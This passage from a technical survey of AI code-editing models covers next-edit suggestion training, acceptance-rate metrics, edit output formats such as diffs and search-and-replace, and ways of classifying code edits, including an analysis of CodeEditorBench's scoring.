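| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Rate at which developers hid suggestions | Implied number of accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
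| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +29.7% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0.0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4.5% |

The April model was clearly more useful, since developers saw more suggestions and accepted a larger share of them. GitHub made the May model suggest edits less often after complaints about too many suggestions. As with Cursor's update, the May model's whole increase in acceptance rate could have come from withholding suggestions that developers would have rejected. The November model had the largest increase in acceptance rate and was also faster, but developers probably accepted slightly fewer suggestions in total. GitHub had tested nearly 30 other candidates over the summer, and none was good enough to replace the May model.

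### Jumping to a distant edit

Early versions of next edit suggestions worked only near the cursor. In *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions*, Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds (2026) extended them to the whole file. Like Ant Group, they trained a separate model to predict where to edit and used the existing edit model to write the edit. A correct jump to a distant edit saves the developer from searching for it, but an unnecessary jump interrupts their work and makes them less likely to trust the next suggestion.

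The team replayed recorded editing sessions and turned each cursor movement into a training example. The first model jumped too often because the data had far more examples of jumping than of staying. The team then added examples in which the cursor should stay, such as when the developer has typed only part of a name. Retraining on this data made the model more accurate at both jumping and staying.

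In an A/B test against the nearby-only version, developers wrote 23% more code through next edit suggestions, but they rejected distant suggestions more often than nearby ones. Duvvur and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to make the model more selective. The reward was higher for predictions close to where the developer's cursor went next, and unnecessary or badly timed jumps were penalized. They report that developers then wrote more code through suggestions and rejected them less often, but they don't give figures. At Ant Group, reinforcement learning had made the location model more likely to suggest jumps, so the effect evidently depends on the reward and the examples.

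The display can also reduce the time lost to a wrong guess. Copilot shows a small preview of a distant edit near the cursor, in empty space where possible, with an excerpt from one changed line. The developer can dismiss it at a glance without leaving the current line. If a glance takes half a second and a useful jump saves eight seconds, the break-even point falls to about 6%.

### Learning from a larger model

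Zed, which makes a code editor of the same name, released its Zeta2 model in 2026. Zed's *We Rebuilt Zeta from the Training Data Up* reports that Zeta2's acceptance rate is 30% better than the first Zeta's. The first Zeta was trained on about 500 hand-picked examples, and Zeta2 on nearly 100,000.

Zed first tried to make training examples from GitHub commits, using a language model to reconstruct the order of the edits. The results were too tidy and lacked the typos and changes of mind of real programming. Zed then collected recordings from users who had agreed to share them and were working on open-source projects.

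Zed gave each of these recordings to a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and trained Zeta2 to reproduce the larger model's prediction instead of what the user did next. Training a small model on a larger one's outputs is called distillation. It avoids the unpredictable edits that Ant Group had to relabel, because the larger model's prediction depends only on information that Zeta2 can also have.

However, the small model can learn the large one's faults. Early versions often deleted what the user had just typed. For example, if a developer had typed `if n` above the `return` line of `last_n`, the model might have removed it as a stray fragment. Zed traced the problem to Sonnet, which tended to tidy the whole region instead of continuing the user's work. The team rewrote Sonnet's instructions so that it would treat the latest edits as intentional. To guide this work, it used a small set of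 handwritten tests that checked for problems such as reversed edits. The team also divided the edit history into smaller steps, so that the model could distinguish the user's current work from edits made ten minutes earlier.

Zed compared Zeta2's predictions with Sonnet's on 5,000 examples and looked at the ones that differed most. Most of these were reasonable alternatives to Sonnet's edits, so Zed had Sonnet write three answers for each example and compared Zeta2's prediction with all of them. This makes the test fairer to valid edits that differ from Sonnet's first answer, but it still measures similarity to Sonnet. If all three answers deleted what the user had typed, a prediction that did the same would score well.

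Zed next tested Zeta2 with its own staff. It then ran the model in the released editor without showing the predictions, to look for technical problems. After that, it gave the model to a growing share of users.

### A lower pass mark for silence

Microsoft's current Copilot model combines completion, nearby edits and distant edits. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* lists "Earn each intervention" among its design principles, and the model's training applies different rules to staying silent and to editing.

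In 45% of the fine-tuning examples, the right answer is no edit. In reinforcement learning, another language model scores the prediction between 0 and 1, and the pass mark depends on what the model did:

- If the reference answer is no edit, any edit fails.
- If the reference answer is an edit and the model suggests one, it needs a score of at least 0.8.
- If the reference answer is an edit but the model stays silent, a separate grader judges whether silence was reasonable, and the pass mark is only 0.5.

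Microsoft found that models did better with real users when it was lenient towards silence in ambiguous cases.

A model could exploit this leniency by staying silent too often, so Microsoft also tested whether it was silent at the right times. The test used recorded situations in which developers had accepted or rejected an earlier model's suggestion. A model that stayed silent at random would be silent equally often in both groups. After fine-tuning, the version for nearby and distant edits was silent 1.59 times as often where developers had rejected the earlier suggestion as where they had accepted it. After two stages of reinforcement learning, the ratio was 2.23. Microsoft had also used these recordings to adjust the grader, so the result isn't fully independent of the training.

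Some interruptions come from how the editor displays suggestions, not from what the model predicts. The editor sometimes displayed an ignored completion again, as a suggested edit, after the cursor moved. When Microsoft stopped this without changing the model, developers dismissed 22.4% fewer suggestions. They also accepted 1.5% fewer, but that drop is well within the margin of error.

### What acceptance rate measures

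Acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions that developers accept, so it doesn't account for useful edits that the editor failed to offer. An editor that shows 10 obvious suggestions and gets 8 accepted has a rate of 80%. One that shows 100 and gets 40 accepted has a rate of 40% but has helped five times as often.

The rate also counts a closing bracket and a ten-line function equally. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) cites research showing that optimising for acceptance leads to shorter and typically less useful suggestions. It adds that a rejected suggestion can still help, for instance by reminding the developer of a function's name even if the arguments are wrong. Accepted code can also be harmful.

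In ByteDance's A/B test, Xu and colleagues found that their old and new models had almost the same acceptance rate, 23.8% and 24.0%. But with the new model, the number of accepted lines per user rose by 9.6% and the typical delay fell from 116 to 71 milliseconds, improvements that acceptance rate alone would not have shown.

Developers may also delete suggestions after accepting them, so Microsoft counts how many accepted characters remain after 30 seconds and after five minutes. When it put its new combined model into the existing editor, the number of accepted suggestions rose by 2.9%, which could be due to chance. But the number of characters remaining after 30 seconds fell by 13.3%. After Microsoft adapted the editor to the model, the fall was only 3.3%, within the margin of error.

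The acceptance rate depends partly on who is using the tool. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) trained a small model to predict, before a suggestion appeared, whether the developer would accept it. The model was right 92.2% of the time on a test with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions. The two most important predictors were the developer's past acceptance rate and the version of the editor. Two products with different users could therefore have different acceptance rates even if their suggestions were equally good.

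Companies also calculate acceptance rates differently. ByteDance leaves out suggestions that developers rejected after seeing them very briefly. Ant Group reports "equivalent" acceptance rates of 43.44% for edits and 51.55% for locations. Chen, Xiao and colleagues obtained these by multiplying the actual rates by 1.84, the average number of lines per accepted suggestion. The result isn't really a rate, since an actual rate of 60% would become 110%. Dividing by 1.84 gives 23.6% and 28.0%, close to ByteDance's figure.

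All the usage figures for Cursor, Copilot, Zeta2, NES, ByteDance's model and JetBrains' completions come from the companies themselves. Zed has published Zeta2's weights, the numbers that define the model, so outsiders can test its predictions, but they can't check its acceptance rate among Zed's users. Cursor, Zed and GitHub, in its 2025 results, don't report margins of error. Microsoft does, and its results show how uncertain such figures can be. Its new model and editor together reduced dismissed suggestions by 10.1%, but the reduction is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the experiment's 12 measures. Microsoft also acknowledges that it chose the released model using the same experiments, which can exaggerate the benefit.

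Tests on recorded code can't yet replace A/B tests. Microsoft compared the offline benchmark scores of 20 versions of its model with their A/B test results. None of the main relationships it examined was statistically significant after correction.

A rise in acceptance rate is most informative when it comes from a randomised test and is reported with the number of suggestions shown and the amount of code developers keep. If the number shown stays the same and the rate rises, the suggestions have probably improved. If the number shown falls, as it did for Cursor and for Copilot in May and November 2025, the editor may only have become better at staying silent, which still helps developers who find the interruptions distracting.

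### How eager should an editor be?

Developers disagree about how often they want suggestions. Some told GitHub that Copilot was too eager, while others wanted it to step in immediately and continuously. Steenhoek and Abdullaev (2026) conclude in *Tune GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions with Configurable Eagerness* that no single default could satisfy everyone, and they describe a setting that lets developers choose.

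The same developer may also want Copilot to anticipate several changes when repeating a familiar pattern, but to help only with the current statement when working through delicate logic. In the earlier example, a suggestion that takes two seconds to read and saves eight if accepted is worth showing if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. If the developer needs another two seconds to regain concentration, the chance has to be above 50%.

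## In what form should a model write its edit?

A model has to write its edit in a form that software can turn into new code. It can write out the whole new file, rewrite one region, list the changed lines as a diff, pair some existing text with its replacement, or write only the text missing from a gap. Longer outputs take more time because a model processes its prompt in parallel but normally writes one token at a time. The form also affects whether anyone notices when the edit is wrong.

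### One change in five forms

Suppose that `last_n` takes up lines 120 and 121 of a 200-line file, and the edit is to add the guard. A model that rewrites the region could write just the function:

```python
def last_n(items, n):
    if n == 0:
        return []
    return items[-n:]
```

As a unified diff, the edit also needs file names, line numbers and some unchanged context:

```diff
--- tools.py
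+++ tools.py
@@ -118,6 +118,8 @@
 
 
 def last_n(items, n):
+    if n == 0:
+        return []
     return items[-n:]
 
 
```

A search-and-replace pair quotes the old code, then gives the new code:

```
SEARCH
def last_n(items, n):
    return items[-n:]
REPLACE WITH
def last_n(items, n):
    if n == 0:
        return []
    return items[-n:]
```

A fill-in-the-middle model writes only the two lines of the guard. These are rough counts, assuming about 10 tokens per line in the rest of the file:

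| Form | Output tokens |
|---|---|
| Whole new file | 2,000 |
| Region of 20 lines around the function | 220 |
| The function alone | 30 |
| Unified diff | 60 |
| Search-and-replace pair | 50 |
| Missing middle | 15 |

The savings are smaller for short code. Liu (2026), in *Copy-as-Decode*, wrote 97 known edits in several forms and counted the tokens. For fixes to short Python functions, the whole function averaged 54 tokens, a unified diff 55 and a search-and-replace pair 38. For longer documents, the same three forms averaged 695, 67 and 45. The savings also shrink as edits get larger, because a search-and-replace pair contains both the old text and the new. It saves nothing once an edit replaces about half the file.

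### How each form fails

A model that writes out the whole file can change any line by accident. While copying line 40, it might "correct" an odd constant that another part of the program depends on. The result is still a complete file, so the software saves it without reporting an error.

Models also sometimes replace code with a comment such as "rest of the function unchanged", and the code is lost if the software saves the output as it stands. This can happen in shorter forms too. *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*, from the open-source coding assistant Aider, reports that GPT-4 Turbo left such comments 12 times across 89 refactoring tasks when writing search-and-replace pairs.

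When a model rewrites only one region, the rest of the file stays unchanged, but the model can't make edits elsewhere, such as adding an import at the top. Filling in a missing middle is even more limited, because the model can't delete or change existing code.

Diffs and search-and-replace pairs have to identify the right place in the file. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested this step separately, using 640 edits to 224 Python files. The intended result was known in advance, so any failure came from applying the edit. To imitate a file that changes after the model has read it, Althoubi altered the indentation or added or removed lines above the edit:

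| How the edit identifies its place | Applied correctly | Wrong result with no error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search text | 17.6% | 0% |
| Search text, with approximate matches allowed | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Unified diff, applied by GNU's patch program | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |
| Line numbers alone | 0% | 99.1% |

In the remaining cases, the software refused the edit, which gives an agent a chance to reread the file and try again. An edit to "lines 120 to 121" contains nothing to check, so if someone has added a line above them, the software overwrites the wrong lines. Naming the function isn't always safe either, because even in unaltered files, 12.7% of edits addressed that way changed another function of the same name.

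Approximate matching looks like the best compromise for single changes, but it produced wrong results 39.3% of the time when an edit had several parts, each with less text to match.

Search text can also match more than one place. Once `last_n` and `last_lines` both have the guard, a search for `if n == 0:` finds two places. Eleven of Liu's 97 search-and-replace edits failed because the text occurred more than once and the software changed the first match. Software that requires a unique match would have rejected those edits.

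Search text won't match the file if the model copies the code incorrectly or if the prompt contains an altered version of it. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026) describes an experiment that compressed the code shown to Claude Sonnet 4.6 to save money. The search text had to match the original file byte for byte, so the number of edits that could be applied fell from 27 out of 40 to 15.

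### Which form do models write best?

Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues (2025), in *Diff-XYZ*, gave models the old and new versions of 1,000 real files and asked them to write the difference. This removes the problem of deciding what to change. These are the shares of answers that reproduced the new version when applied to the old one:

| Model | Unified diff | Search and replace |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 81% | 95% |
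| Claude 4 Sonnet | 82% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 23% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 6% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 50% | 7% |

Search and replace worked better than diffs for every model here except the smallest GPT. Wrong line numbers can't explain most of the difference, because the software used line numbers only when it had to choose between matches. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that a diff demands more of the model, such as keeping the context lines consistent, while each search-and-replace pair is independent of the others.

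By contrast, Aider's earlier results seem to favor unified diffs. On its 89 refactoring tasks, GPT-4 Turbo scored 20% with search-and-replace pairs and 61% with unified diffs. But Aider had told the model to leave out line numbers, and its software treated each part of the diff as a search and replacement, so the test compared two ways of writing much the same edit. Aider attributes the improvement to less "lazy" coding. Something else must also have contributed, because the number of tasks with placeholder comments fell only from 12 to 4, while the number solved rose by about 36.

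Aider's software also tolerated many errors in the diffs, such as missing blank lines or wrong indentation. Without this tolerance, editing errors on an older set of exercises were nine times as common.

Both tests prompted existing models, which may simply have seen more of one format in training. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* instead trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, separately on each format. These are average pass@1 scores over four benchmarks, one of which counts twice because it has two stages:

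| Format used in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Whole code | 57.1% |
| Unified diff, placed by line number | 33.2% |
| The same, with line numbers shown in the input | 37.7% |
| Diff placed by its surrounding text | 45.1% |
| Search and replace | 55.9% |
| Replacement of whole functions or similar units | 57.3% |

The model couldn't write line numbers reliably, even after training and with the numbers included in its input. The software in this experiment used those numbers without checking the context, so nearly every diff applied but many damaged the code. GNU's patch program would have rejected many of them.

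Replacing whole functions did as well as rewriting everything, perhaps because a complete function looks more like the code in a model's training data than a few scattered lines do. In *CODESTRUCT*, Kim, Hsu and colleagues found a similar benefit for agents. Letting them edit named parts of a program instead of matching text raised scores on SWE-bench Verified by 1.2–5.0% across six models and cut token use by 12–38% for most of them.

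### Labels in place of quotations

Can Bölük (2026), in *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, proposes a safer way to use line numbers. When the model reads a file, each line comes with a label, such as `120:a3`, made up of its line number and a short code calculated from its contents. The model refers to these labels in its edit, so it doesn't have to quote the old text. If a line has changed since the model read it, the code probably won't match, and the software will then reject the edit.

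Bölük tested 16 models on small bugs planted in React, a JavaScript library. A patch format similar to OpenAI's was the worst for nearly every model, while the labels matched or beat search and replace for most. Grok Code Fast 1 scored 6.7% with patches and 68.3% with labels. Much of that gap probably reflects unfamiliarity with the patch format, since OpenAI trains its own models to use it.

*Hashline vs Replace*, a small replication by the developer nwyin, found no clear winner between search and replace and labels. It tested three models on 20 tasks in each of three programming languages. Across all models and languages, search and replace succeeded 143 times out of 180 and labels 136 times. In Python, labels did worse with all three models. Search and replace usually failed because the model invented text or copied line numbers into the search text. Only one of the 20 failed edits had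 a whitespace error, the kind that approximate matching is meant to fix.

Line numbers can still be useful in the input. In Ant Group's NES, Chen, Xiao and colleagues put the absolute line number on every line of the diffs that record a developer's earlier edits:

```
120   def last_n(items, n):
121+      if n == 0:
122+          return []
123       return items[-n:]
```

An ordinary diff gives line numbers only at the start of each block, so the model has to count lines to work out where an edit happened. In the NES format, the model can read each edit's location directly, which helps it predict where the next one will be.

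### Letting a second model apply the edit

Another approach divides the work between two models. A large model writes a sketch of the edit, and a smaller one merges it into the file:

```python
# ... existing code ...
def last_n(items, n):
    if n == 0:
        return []
    return items[-n:]
# ... existing code ...
```

Placeholder comments ruin a full rewrite, but they are useful here because the second, smaller model replaces them with the unchanged code they stand for. The large model writes a sketch of perhaps 40 tokens and doesn't have to quote anything exactly. The small model has to put the sketch in the right place and copy everything else faithfully. *AiXapply* (2026) treats this task as separate from deciding on the edit.

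Small models need training to do this well. *Cascaded Code Editing* found that they did poorly on long files and on sketches covering several files. Training raised the scores of Qwen2.5-Coder models by 12.6% to 158.1%, depending on their size. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the sketches and a trained 14-billion-parameter model applied them, the score on Aider's benchmark was 11.1% higher than when DeepSeek-R1 made the edits itself.

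The second model still has to write out the whole file, so this approach has all the risks of a full rewrite. The model also has to produce 2,000 tokens for a two-line change, which is practical only if it generates them very quickly.

### Using the old code as a draft

Speculative decoding makes this possible. A model can check a run of proposed tokens in one pass, much as it reads a prompt, and this takes far less time than writing them one by one. Usually a smaller model proposes the tokens. In editing, most of the new file is identical to the old one, so the old code can serve as the proposal. With *EfficientEdit* (2025), for example, adding the guard would go roughly like this:

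1. The software proposes a long stretch of the old file, and the model checks it in one pass.
2. It accepts everything up to the end of line 120, because it would have written the same tokens itself.
3. The old file continues with `return`, but the model's own choice is `if`. The software discards the rest of the proposal.
4. The model generates the guard.
5. The software finds where the old code resumes and proposes the remaining lines.

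Speculative decoding gives the same result as if the model had written every token itself, so it doesn't prevent accidental changes. If the model would have altered line 40, it rejects the old line 40 and writes its own.

The speed depends on how much of the code changes. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) gives the number of tokens produced per second as proportional to

(1 − (1 − D)ᴷ⁺¹) / D,

where K is the number of tokens proposed at a time and D is the edit cost, roughly the share of tokens that change. The formula is the average number of tokens gained per pass if the model accepts each proposed token with probability 1 − D. With K = 10, a pass yields about 8.6 tokens when 5% of the code changes and 3.3 when 30% does. Unnecessary edits therefore slow the model down as well as giving the developer more to review.

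In Ant Group's tests, speculative decoding raised the edit model's output from 85 to 125 tokens per second. Fireworks, which ran a 70-billion-parameter model that applied edits for Cursor, reports about 1,000 tokens per second. At that speed, rewriting the 200-line file takes two seconds. A model writing 100 tokens per second would finish the 60-token diff in 0.6 seconds, so a shorter format can still be faster.

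Liu proposes skipping the check. The model would write an instruction to copy lines 1–120, then the guard, then an instruction to copy lines 121–200. Copied lines can't contain accidental changes, but the model has to get the line numbers right. When Liu randomly shifted the numbers in correct instructions by at most one line, only 15.5% of the results were still correct.

### Rewriting a smaller region

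Zed's Zeta2 wrote out a large region around the cursor with its edits included. Its successor, Zeta2.1, writes only the part around the code it changes. Zed reports these results:

| | Zeta2 | Zeta2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average output | about 270 tokens | about 90 tokens |
| Median response time | 189 ms | 136 ms |
| Response time that 90% of requests stay within | 401 ms | 350 ms |

The output fell by two-thirds but the median response time fell by only 28%, partly because the model still has to read the prompt. Zeta2 was also already generating tokens much faster than Ant Group's 125 per second, a rate at which 270 tokens would take more than two seconds. If Zed was already using the old code as a draft, the unchanged lines that Zeta2.1 leaves out had taken little time to generate.

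Zed needs 30% fewer servers for the same traffic. The acceptance rate rose by 0.51% and explicit rejections fell by 4.10%, so the shorter format doesn't seem to have made the suggestions worse.

### Matching the form to the task

For completion at the cursor, the natural choice is for the model to write only the missing middle, since the editor already has the cursor position and nothing else in the file can change.

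Rewriting a small region suits intrinsic editing because the next edit may delete or replace code, and the suggestion has to appear within a fraction of a second. The editor already has the location of the region it gave the model, so the model doesn't have to quote the old code to show where the edit goes.

Bug fixes and instructed edits often change several places in long files. Search and replace works well for capable models if the software rejects search text that matches more than once, because an agent can then quote more of the surrounding code. Replacing whole functions is a good alternative, especially for weaker models. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), two small models, gemma3 and llama3.1, almost never produced a valid edit block. They were right in nearly every run when they only had to return the corrected functions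 and had review comments attached to the relevant code.

Rewriting the whole file makes sense when the file is short or most of it changes. Aider's *Editing format* also recommends it for unfamiliar models, because it is the easiest form to write.

A model can learn to choose the form of its edit, but prompting alone may not be enough. In *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, GPT-5 picked the shorter of two forms only 56.5% of the time when given instructions and one example, while a small model trained to choose did so 91.0% of the time. On 80 of the longer CanItEdit problems, a model trained to choose between writing the whole code and replacing functions scored 40.7% with an average of 482 tokens, compared with 39.8% and 648 tokens for always writing the whole code.

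Most coding tools choose the edit format in advance. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, Aider has 13 edit formats for different models, while OpenCode chooses between search-and-replace and a diff based on which the model handles better.

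## How else are code edits sorted, and do the sortings agree?

Researchers also sort edits by purpose, such as fixing a bug, adding a feature or making a program faster, and did so long before models wrote code. A written request can serve any of these purposes, so sorting by purpose gives different groups from sorting by what the model receives. The systems that sort by purpose also differ from one another, mainly in where they place new features.

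### Corrective, adaptive and perfective changes

The best-known system comes from Swanson (1976), in *The Dimensions of Maintenance*, who divided the work of maintaining software into three classes. Godfrey and German, in *The Past, Present, and Future of Software Evolution*, put them into modern terms:

- Corrective changes fix bugs.
- Adaptive changes let a system run in a new technical environment, such as a new operating system.
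- Perfective changes improve the system in any other way, for example with new features, more speed or better documentation.

Godfrey and German point out that these classes depend on the developer's intent, not on what changes in the code. The same diff can therefore belong to different classes. Adding the guard to `last_n` is corrective if a user has reported the fault. If a developer notices the faulty slice before it causes any trouble, the same two lines count as "preventive" in some later systems.

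Other researchers put new features in a different class. Levin and Yehudai (2019), in *Towards Software Analytics*, follow definitions from 2000 in which adaptive changes add features and perfective changes restructure code to make future work easier. They argue that developers now add features far more often than they move software to new platforms, and that earlier definitions have no sensible place for restructuring.

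Cassano and colleagues sort the CanItEdit problems into three groups of 35, citing both Swanson and an earlier paper by Levin and Yehudai. They put new requirements in the adaptive class and improvements to existing features in the perfective class. Their split is closer to the later definitions. The final draft of an international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software engineering — Software life cycle processes — Maintenance* (2021), has a separate "additive" class for new features.

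| Edit | Swanson's classes, in modern terms | Levin and Yehudai | ISO/IEC/IEEE draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a reported fault in `last_n` | Corrective | Corrective | Corrective |
| Add a new `first_n` function | Perfective | Adaptive | Additive |
| Replace a call that the next version of Python will drop | Adaptive | No clear place | Adaptive |
| Split a long function in two without changing its results | Perfective | Perfective | Perfective |

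The last edit would be hard to include in CanItEdit, where every program must fail at least one test before it is edited, because ordinary tests can't distinguish two programs that behave alike.

The change of meaning also makes older statistics easy to misread. *Distribution of Maintenance Categories* (Schach, 2003) cites a 1978 survey by Lientz, Swanson and Tompkins in which perfective work took up 60.3% of maintenance effort, adaptive work 18.2% and corrective work 17.4%. Swanson co-wrote the survey, so the 60.3% presumably includes new features. A reader using the later definitions could conclude that developers spent most of their time restructuring code. Measurements of three products gave a different distribution from the survey.

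Someone who has only the code and the commit message has to guess the purpose of a commit. In *Boosting Automatic Commit Classification Into Maintenance Activities By Utilizing Source Code Changes* (2017), Levin and Yehudai labelled 1,151 commits from 11 Java projects by hand and trained a classifier on the words in the messages and the kinds of code change. It chose the right class 76% of the time, compared with about 52% for earlier work across several projects. Today's language models, which came later, may do better. But the code is sometimes a poor guide to purpose, since added functionality was common in both adaptive and perfective commits. In *Types of software evolution and software maintenance*, Khan, Chapin and colleagues classify the work by observable evidence of what maintainers did, rather than by guessing their intentions.

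### The labels developers put on commits

Many projects now ask developers to record the purpose themselves. Under the Conventional Commits specification, each commit message starts with a type, such as `feat` for a new feature or `fix` for a bug fix. Other common types include `refactor` (restructuring), `perf` (performance), `docs`, `test`, `build`, `ci` (automated checks) and `chore` (miscellaneous upkeep). According to *ComBeautify* (2026), the specification defines only `feat` and `fix`, and projects give the others their own meanings. *CommitSuite* (2026) uses ten types, with a one-line definition for each.

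Even with fixed definitions, the types overlap. *Detecting Multiple Semantic Concerns in Tangled Code Commits* (2026) cites the observation that some types describe a purpose while others, such as `docs` and `test`, describe what changed. Correcting a wrong example in a docstring could therefore be either `fix` or `docs`. The paper also cites researchers who dropped `perf` and `chore` because people couldn't apply them reliably.

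A commit can also make two kinds of change but be labelled with only one. *PROBE* (2026), which compares the bugs that coding agents find with those that maintainers fix, counts a commit as a bug fix if any part of it repairs a real bug. One of its examples is a large refactoring that also corrects an off-by-one error. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur told their labelling model to choose the dominant intent, so their audit would probably count the same commit as refactoring.

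Researchers used commit types to compare CanItEdit and EDIT-Bench with AIDev, a collection of GitHub pull requests. Both benchmarks lack the types `docs`, `chore`, `build` and `ci`, which together make up 31.4% of the human pull requests and 19.8% of those by AI agents. Performance work makes up nearly 5% of each benchmark, compared with about 1% of the pull requests.

The labels also differ from the benchmarks' own:

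| Benchmark | Its own categories | Commit types in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| CanItEdit | One third each corrective, perfective and adaptive | 47.6% `feat`, 38.1% `fix`, 14.3% other |
| EDIT-Bench | 43% feature addition, 27% modification, 22% bug fixing, 8% optimization | 42.6% `feat`, 36.1% `fix`, 21.3% other |

In CanItEdit, 90 of the 105 problems were labelled `feat` or `fix`. Only 70 are corrective or adaptive, so at least 20 of the 35 perfective problems must have received one of those labels. In EDIT-Bench, the number of bug fixes rose from about 24 to 39, probably because commit types have no equivalent of "modification". Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur acknowledge that the types were meant for commit messages and may not suit editing tasks. The finding that both benchmarks lack documentation and build work is still solid, because no plausible relabelling would classify a third of either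 benchmark as such tasks.

### CodeEditorBench

The benchmark *CodeEditorBench* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2024) sorts edits by purpose. It takes four kinds of edit from the stages of a software project: debugging, translating code into another programming language, polishing (making code more efficient) and requirement switching (changing code to solve a related problem).

Their definitions use a set R of inputs x and desired outputs y, as DebugBench's definition of a correct repair does, with a_c(x) for the output of code c on input x:

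- Debugging turns faulty code into c′ such that a_c′(x) = y for every pair in R.
- Translating turns code in one language into c′ in another, with a_c(x) = a_c′(x) = y for every pair.
- Polishing also keeps every output correct, and requires that time(c′) ≤ time(c) or memory(c′) ≤ memory(c), on average.
- Requirement switching starts with code that solves problem A and produces c′ that gives the right output for every pair in problem B's set.

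The 7,961 tasks come from five collections of programming problems, including LeetCode. Guo and colleagues left out long programs. For debugging, they had a model insert between one and four errors into working code, much as the DebugBench team had done. For translating and polishing, they selected programs at three levels of complexity in a ratio of 3:4:1. For requirement switching, they paired problems that LeetCode lists as similar, and also paired problems that had at least four identical topic tags and closely matching descriptions.

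Tasks have at least eight tests each and 44 on average. When a problem had too few, Guo and colleagues used language models to generate new inputs. They didn't trust the models to supply the outputs, so they ran a known solution to get them.

They tested 19 models and took their main results from a subset of newer problems, which the models were less likely to have seen in training. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter instruct model fixed 48.7% of the bugs in the full set but only 27.5% in the newer subset. These are some of the scores on the newer problems, without worked examples in the prompt:

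| Model | Debugging | Translating | Requirement switching | Polishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 31.6% | 46.5% | 26.4% | 1.12% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 29.0% | 47.5% | 17.7% | 0.09% |
| Gemini Ultra | 30.4% | 37.8% | 4.1% | 5.31% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, 33 billion parameters | 23.6% | 36.8% | 14.1% | 6.02% |
| OctoCoder | 4.2% | 39.2% | 3.0% | 1.39% |

The first three columns show pass@1. The polishing score is an average saving in time and memory, so its small numbers aren't comparable with the others. GPT-4 was first in debugging and requirement switching and second in translating, but only eleventh in polishing. All these models are now out of date, so the results are mainly useful for understanding the benchmark.

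### Can unchanged code count as polished?

A model can meet the definition of polishing by returning the code unchanged, because the outputs stay correct and the "≤" allows time and memory equal to the original's. The formula for translation has the same gap, since the requirement to use a new language appears only in the surrounding text.

The actual scoring is stricter. For translation, the software runs the answer in the target language, where unchanged code would normally fail. For polishing, an answer has to pass all the tests and use strictly less time or memory than the original. If T and M are the original's average time and memory, and T′ and M′ are those of the new code, the score is

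max(½[(T − T′)/T + (M − M′)/M], 0).

A program that runs 10% faster but uses 50% more memory would get zero, even though it satisfies the written definition. Unchanged code should also get zero, but measurements of running time vary. Guo and colleagues average the original over 20 runs and the model's code over only two. Suppose an exact copy appears 4% faster half the time and 4% slower otherwise, with the same memory use. It scores 2% when it appears faster and 0 when it appears slower, because scores can't go below zero, so its average is 1%.

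That is close to GPT-4's 1.12%. The 4% is only an illustration, because the paper doesn't report how much the measurements vary. It does report that many answers, across all the models, were exact copies. GPT-4 may often have left the code alone, so its low score is weak evidence that it tried to optimize the code and failed.

The original code was correct, but only 37.5% of the polished versions passed all the tests. About half of those, or 19.2% of the total, also counted as more efficient.

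### Four purposes, nearly the same prompt

Cassano and colleagues object that CodeEditorBench uses fixed prompts and competitive programming problems, and lacks CanItEdit's range of topics and paired instructions. The appendix to the CodeEditorBench paper gives one prompt template for each kind of task, with the code and a sample test filled in. The debugging template, for example, asks the model to correct the code and make sure it passes the test. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur left CodeEditorBench out of their audit on the grounds that a language model had generated its instructions. The templates fit Cassano and colleagues' description better, but by either account no developer wrote a request for a particular edit.

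The template matters most for requirement switching, because it never describes the new requirement in words. In one example, the model receives a function for a problem about taking books from shelves and has to write a related function that returns 15 for the list {1, 4, 3, 7, 4, 5} and k = 3. Many rules would give 15, so the model has to guess the right one or recognise the problem from its training data. This could explain much of the low pass rate of 11.2% across all models.

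The paper's answer for this example is also wrong. Its code starts from the length of the list, six, and can only return six or less. Even so, adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the requirement-switching scores of all 19 models, perhaps because the examples showed what form the answer should take.

In a requirement-switching task, nearly all the specific information comes from an example of the desired behaviour. In the notation P(c′ | c, I, L, F, H), this is the same kind of evidence as a failing test (F), although the purpose isn't to fix a bug.

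### Crossing purpose with input

Any of the purposes can occur with any of the inputs. Each cell below has an example, and the name of a benchmark if one tests that combination and identifies the purpose:

| Purpose | Failing test or error message (F) | Marked gap (L) | Written request (I) | Recent edits (H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a fault | A test shows that `last_n` returns the whole list for n = 0. Benchmark: HumanEvalFix | The cursor is above the `return` line, where the guard belongs | "Return an empty list when n is 0." Benchmarks: CanItEdit, EDIT-Bench | The developer adds a guard to `last_lines`, and the editor offers one for `last_n` |
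| Add or change behaviour | A new test calls `last_n` with a `reverse` option that doesn't exist yet. Benchmark: CodeEditorBench (requirement switching) | The developer adds `reverse=False` to the first line and leaves a gap for the code that uses it | "Add an option to reverse the result." Benchmarks: CanItEdit, EDIT-Bench | The developer adds `reverse` to `last_lines`, and the editor offers it for `last_n` |
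| Improve code without changing its results | A speed test takes too long | The cursor is where a docstring belongs | "Make this use less memory." Benchmarks: CodeEditorBench (polishing), EDIT-Bench | The developer renames `items` in one place, and the editor offers to rename the rest |
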